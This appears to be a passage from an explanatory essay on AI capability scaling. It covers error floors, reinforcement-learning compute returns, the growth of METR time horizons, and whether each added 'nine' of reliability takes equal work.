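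Later work has found jumps that scoring doesn't explain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition differed only in their random seeds, yet their results on sums longer than those in training fell into separate clusters. This happened even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal workings during a single training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't remove it.

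A flat score on a long task can hide steady progress that a developer has already paid for. But some abilities improve suddenly, and then a smooth curve fitted to small models can give a very wrong estimate of the compute needed for a larger model.

### When errors stop falling

A power law with nothing added lets the error rate approach zero. If some errors remain however much compute a developer uses, the formula becomes

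ε = ε∞ + k × C^(−α),

where ε∞ is the *error floor*. The 50% horizon can then never exceed about 0.693/ε∞. The table assumes α = 0.3 and an avoidable error rate that starts at 1%.

| Compute | Horizon with no floor | Horizon with a floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 63 |
| 10 | 138 | 115 |
| 100 | 276 | 197 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 307 |
| 1 million | 4,373 | 598 |
| 1 billion | 34,739 | 679 |
| No limit | No limit | 693 |

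With the floor, the first tenfold increase in compute still lengthens the horizon by 83%, but going from a million to a billion units lengthens it by only 14%. The floor is hard to see in advance because it lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point at the start. Krajewski and colleagues' main formula has no floor, and prediction errors of two points could easily hide one this small.

Some of the error floor can come from the benchmark rather than the model. If 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and the formula gives it a horizon of 34 questions although its true horizon is unlimited. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula that caps accuracy below 100% to allow for mislabelled and ambiguous questions. But when a real request is ambiguous, an agent that guesses wrongly what its user wanted has failed. The agent might get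 the missing information by asking the user, but more training compute can't supply it.

### The price of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time measuring the returns. They found that the pass rate R, on problems held back from training, followed

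R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute needed to get half the gain, and B sets how quickly the pass rate rises with compute. The best recipe had a B of about 2, so close to the ceiling, ten times the compute would remove about 99% of the remaining gap. But for a model with 8 billion parameters the ceiling was 61%, which means a 50% horizon of 1.4 problems.

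This ceiling depended on the model and the recipe. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer near a ceiling may therefore gain much more from an engineering change than from a longer run.

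It can be hard to tell when the plateau is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only at budgets most projects never reach.

OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to cut the error rate. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in o1's reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to think about each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. The odds of a right answer rose about fourfold in the first case and sixteenfold in the second, so they grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.3 and 0.6, respectively.

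If those trends continued at high accuracy, cutting the error rate tenfold would take about 2,000 times as much reinforcement learning or about 46 times as much thinking. Both figures are extrapolated from mid-range accuracies, where a ceiling on accuracy would be hard to detect. A company pays for training once but pays for extra thinking every time somebody uses the model. Fogelson and colleagues, citing work by Ord, note that extra thinking has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

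Reinforcement learning was still an excellent use of compute at first, because companies had devoted so little to it. If it uses 1% as much compute as *pretraining*, the initial training on text, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to total training compute. If it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. According to xAI's own chart, Grok 4 was using roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025.

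An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that October that the easy gains were nearly over. Using a chain of rough estimates, it calculated that another advance like that from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The horizons METR has measured since then show no such slowdown, roughly tripling between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can also improve their methods, so the amount of scaling an old method would need is a poor guide to what further progress will require.

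### Why time horizons have grown

Growth in compute explains only part of the growth in METR's time horizons. If training compute grows fourfold a year and α is 0.454, compute alone would double horizons about every 13 months, while METR's long-run doubling time is about seven months. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms, which by their estimate made each unit of compute 3.5 times as effective every year. They calculated this figure from the growth that compute left unexplained, so it accounts for the difference by construction, but it also agrees with an earlier estimate made by a different method. The uncertainty is large, with a range of about 1.9 to 37 times a year.

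Growth since 2023 is harder to explain this way. With the same exponent, METR's doubling time of 131 days would require the combined effect of compute and algorithms to grow about 70-fold a year. A plausible reason for the difference is that early reinforcement learning added a great deal of ability but little to the total cost of training.

Whitfill and colleagues also calculated how slower growth in compute would affect horizons. They assumed that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out a feedback loop of AI speeding up its own research. Under this assumption, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggested. For 80% success, the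 delay was seven years.

Even the earlier date now looks too late. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps growing at the pace since 2023, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. Slower growth in compute could still delay that, but the forecast started from too low a horizon.

Another Effective Altruism Forum post emphasises data. It treats a task's length as a rough count of its distinct subtasks, and the hazard rate as the share of possible subtasks that the agent can't yet do. As developers exponentially increase the number of relevant examples, that share shrinks exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially. The author calls the link to data a best guess and acknowledges that it doesn't explain why thinking longer helps.

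Some evidence suggests that training data matters. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, which is web text, the models improved on general questions but did no better than chance on mathematics and programming. Extra compute didn't help in those subjects without the right examples. But data can't be the whole explanation, because all the Llama 3.1 models learned from the same text and the larger ones still had longer horizons.

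If the data account is right, horizons should grow more slowly once developers can no longer expand their training data as fast. For example, if the relevant data now grows tenfold a year and horizons double every four months, the same power law implies that fourfold annual growth in data would lengthen the doubling time to between six and seven months, and 1.5-fold growth would lengthen it to almost two years. Skill in software would also do little for fields without comparable practice material, which fits METR's finding that horizons are much shorter for operating a computer by sight.

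### Whether every nine takes the same work

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, gave a more optimistic rule in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, which is why a nearly perfect test drive in about 2014 did not lead quickly to a finished product. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

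This is an experienced engineer's judgement, and Karpathy said he was unsure of the number. Taken literally, it means the horizon grows exponentially with work, whereas under the power law it grows much more slowly than compute. The two rules can both hold if "work" means years in which a team's computers, data and tools keep improving. If compute grows fourfold a year and α = 0.3, each nine takes about five and a half years. Tesla's two or three nines in five years is much faster, so on those numbers it would have needed better methods as well as more compute.

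Patel objected that self-driving teams had to solve basic perception first, while today's models already have much of that ability. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps to fill. He also thought that production software resembles driving more than people assume, because one mistake can expose millions of people's private data.

Each additional nine of accuracy takes about ten times as much testing, even if the engineering work stays the same. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 1,000 steps, a tester needs about 3,000 independent steps in a row without an error. For one error in 10,000, the number is about 30,000. Finding errors to fix gets harder at the same rate, because a system that fails a tenth as often has to run ten times as long to produce as many failures. A carmaker with a large fleet or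 an AI company with many users can still collect these failures, provided that somebody notices when the system is wrong.
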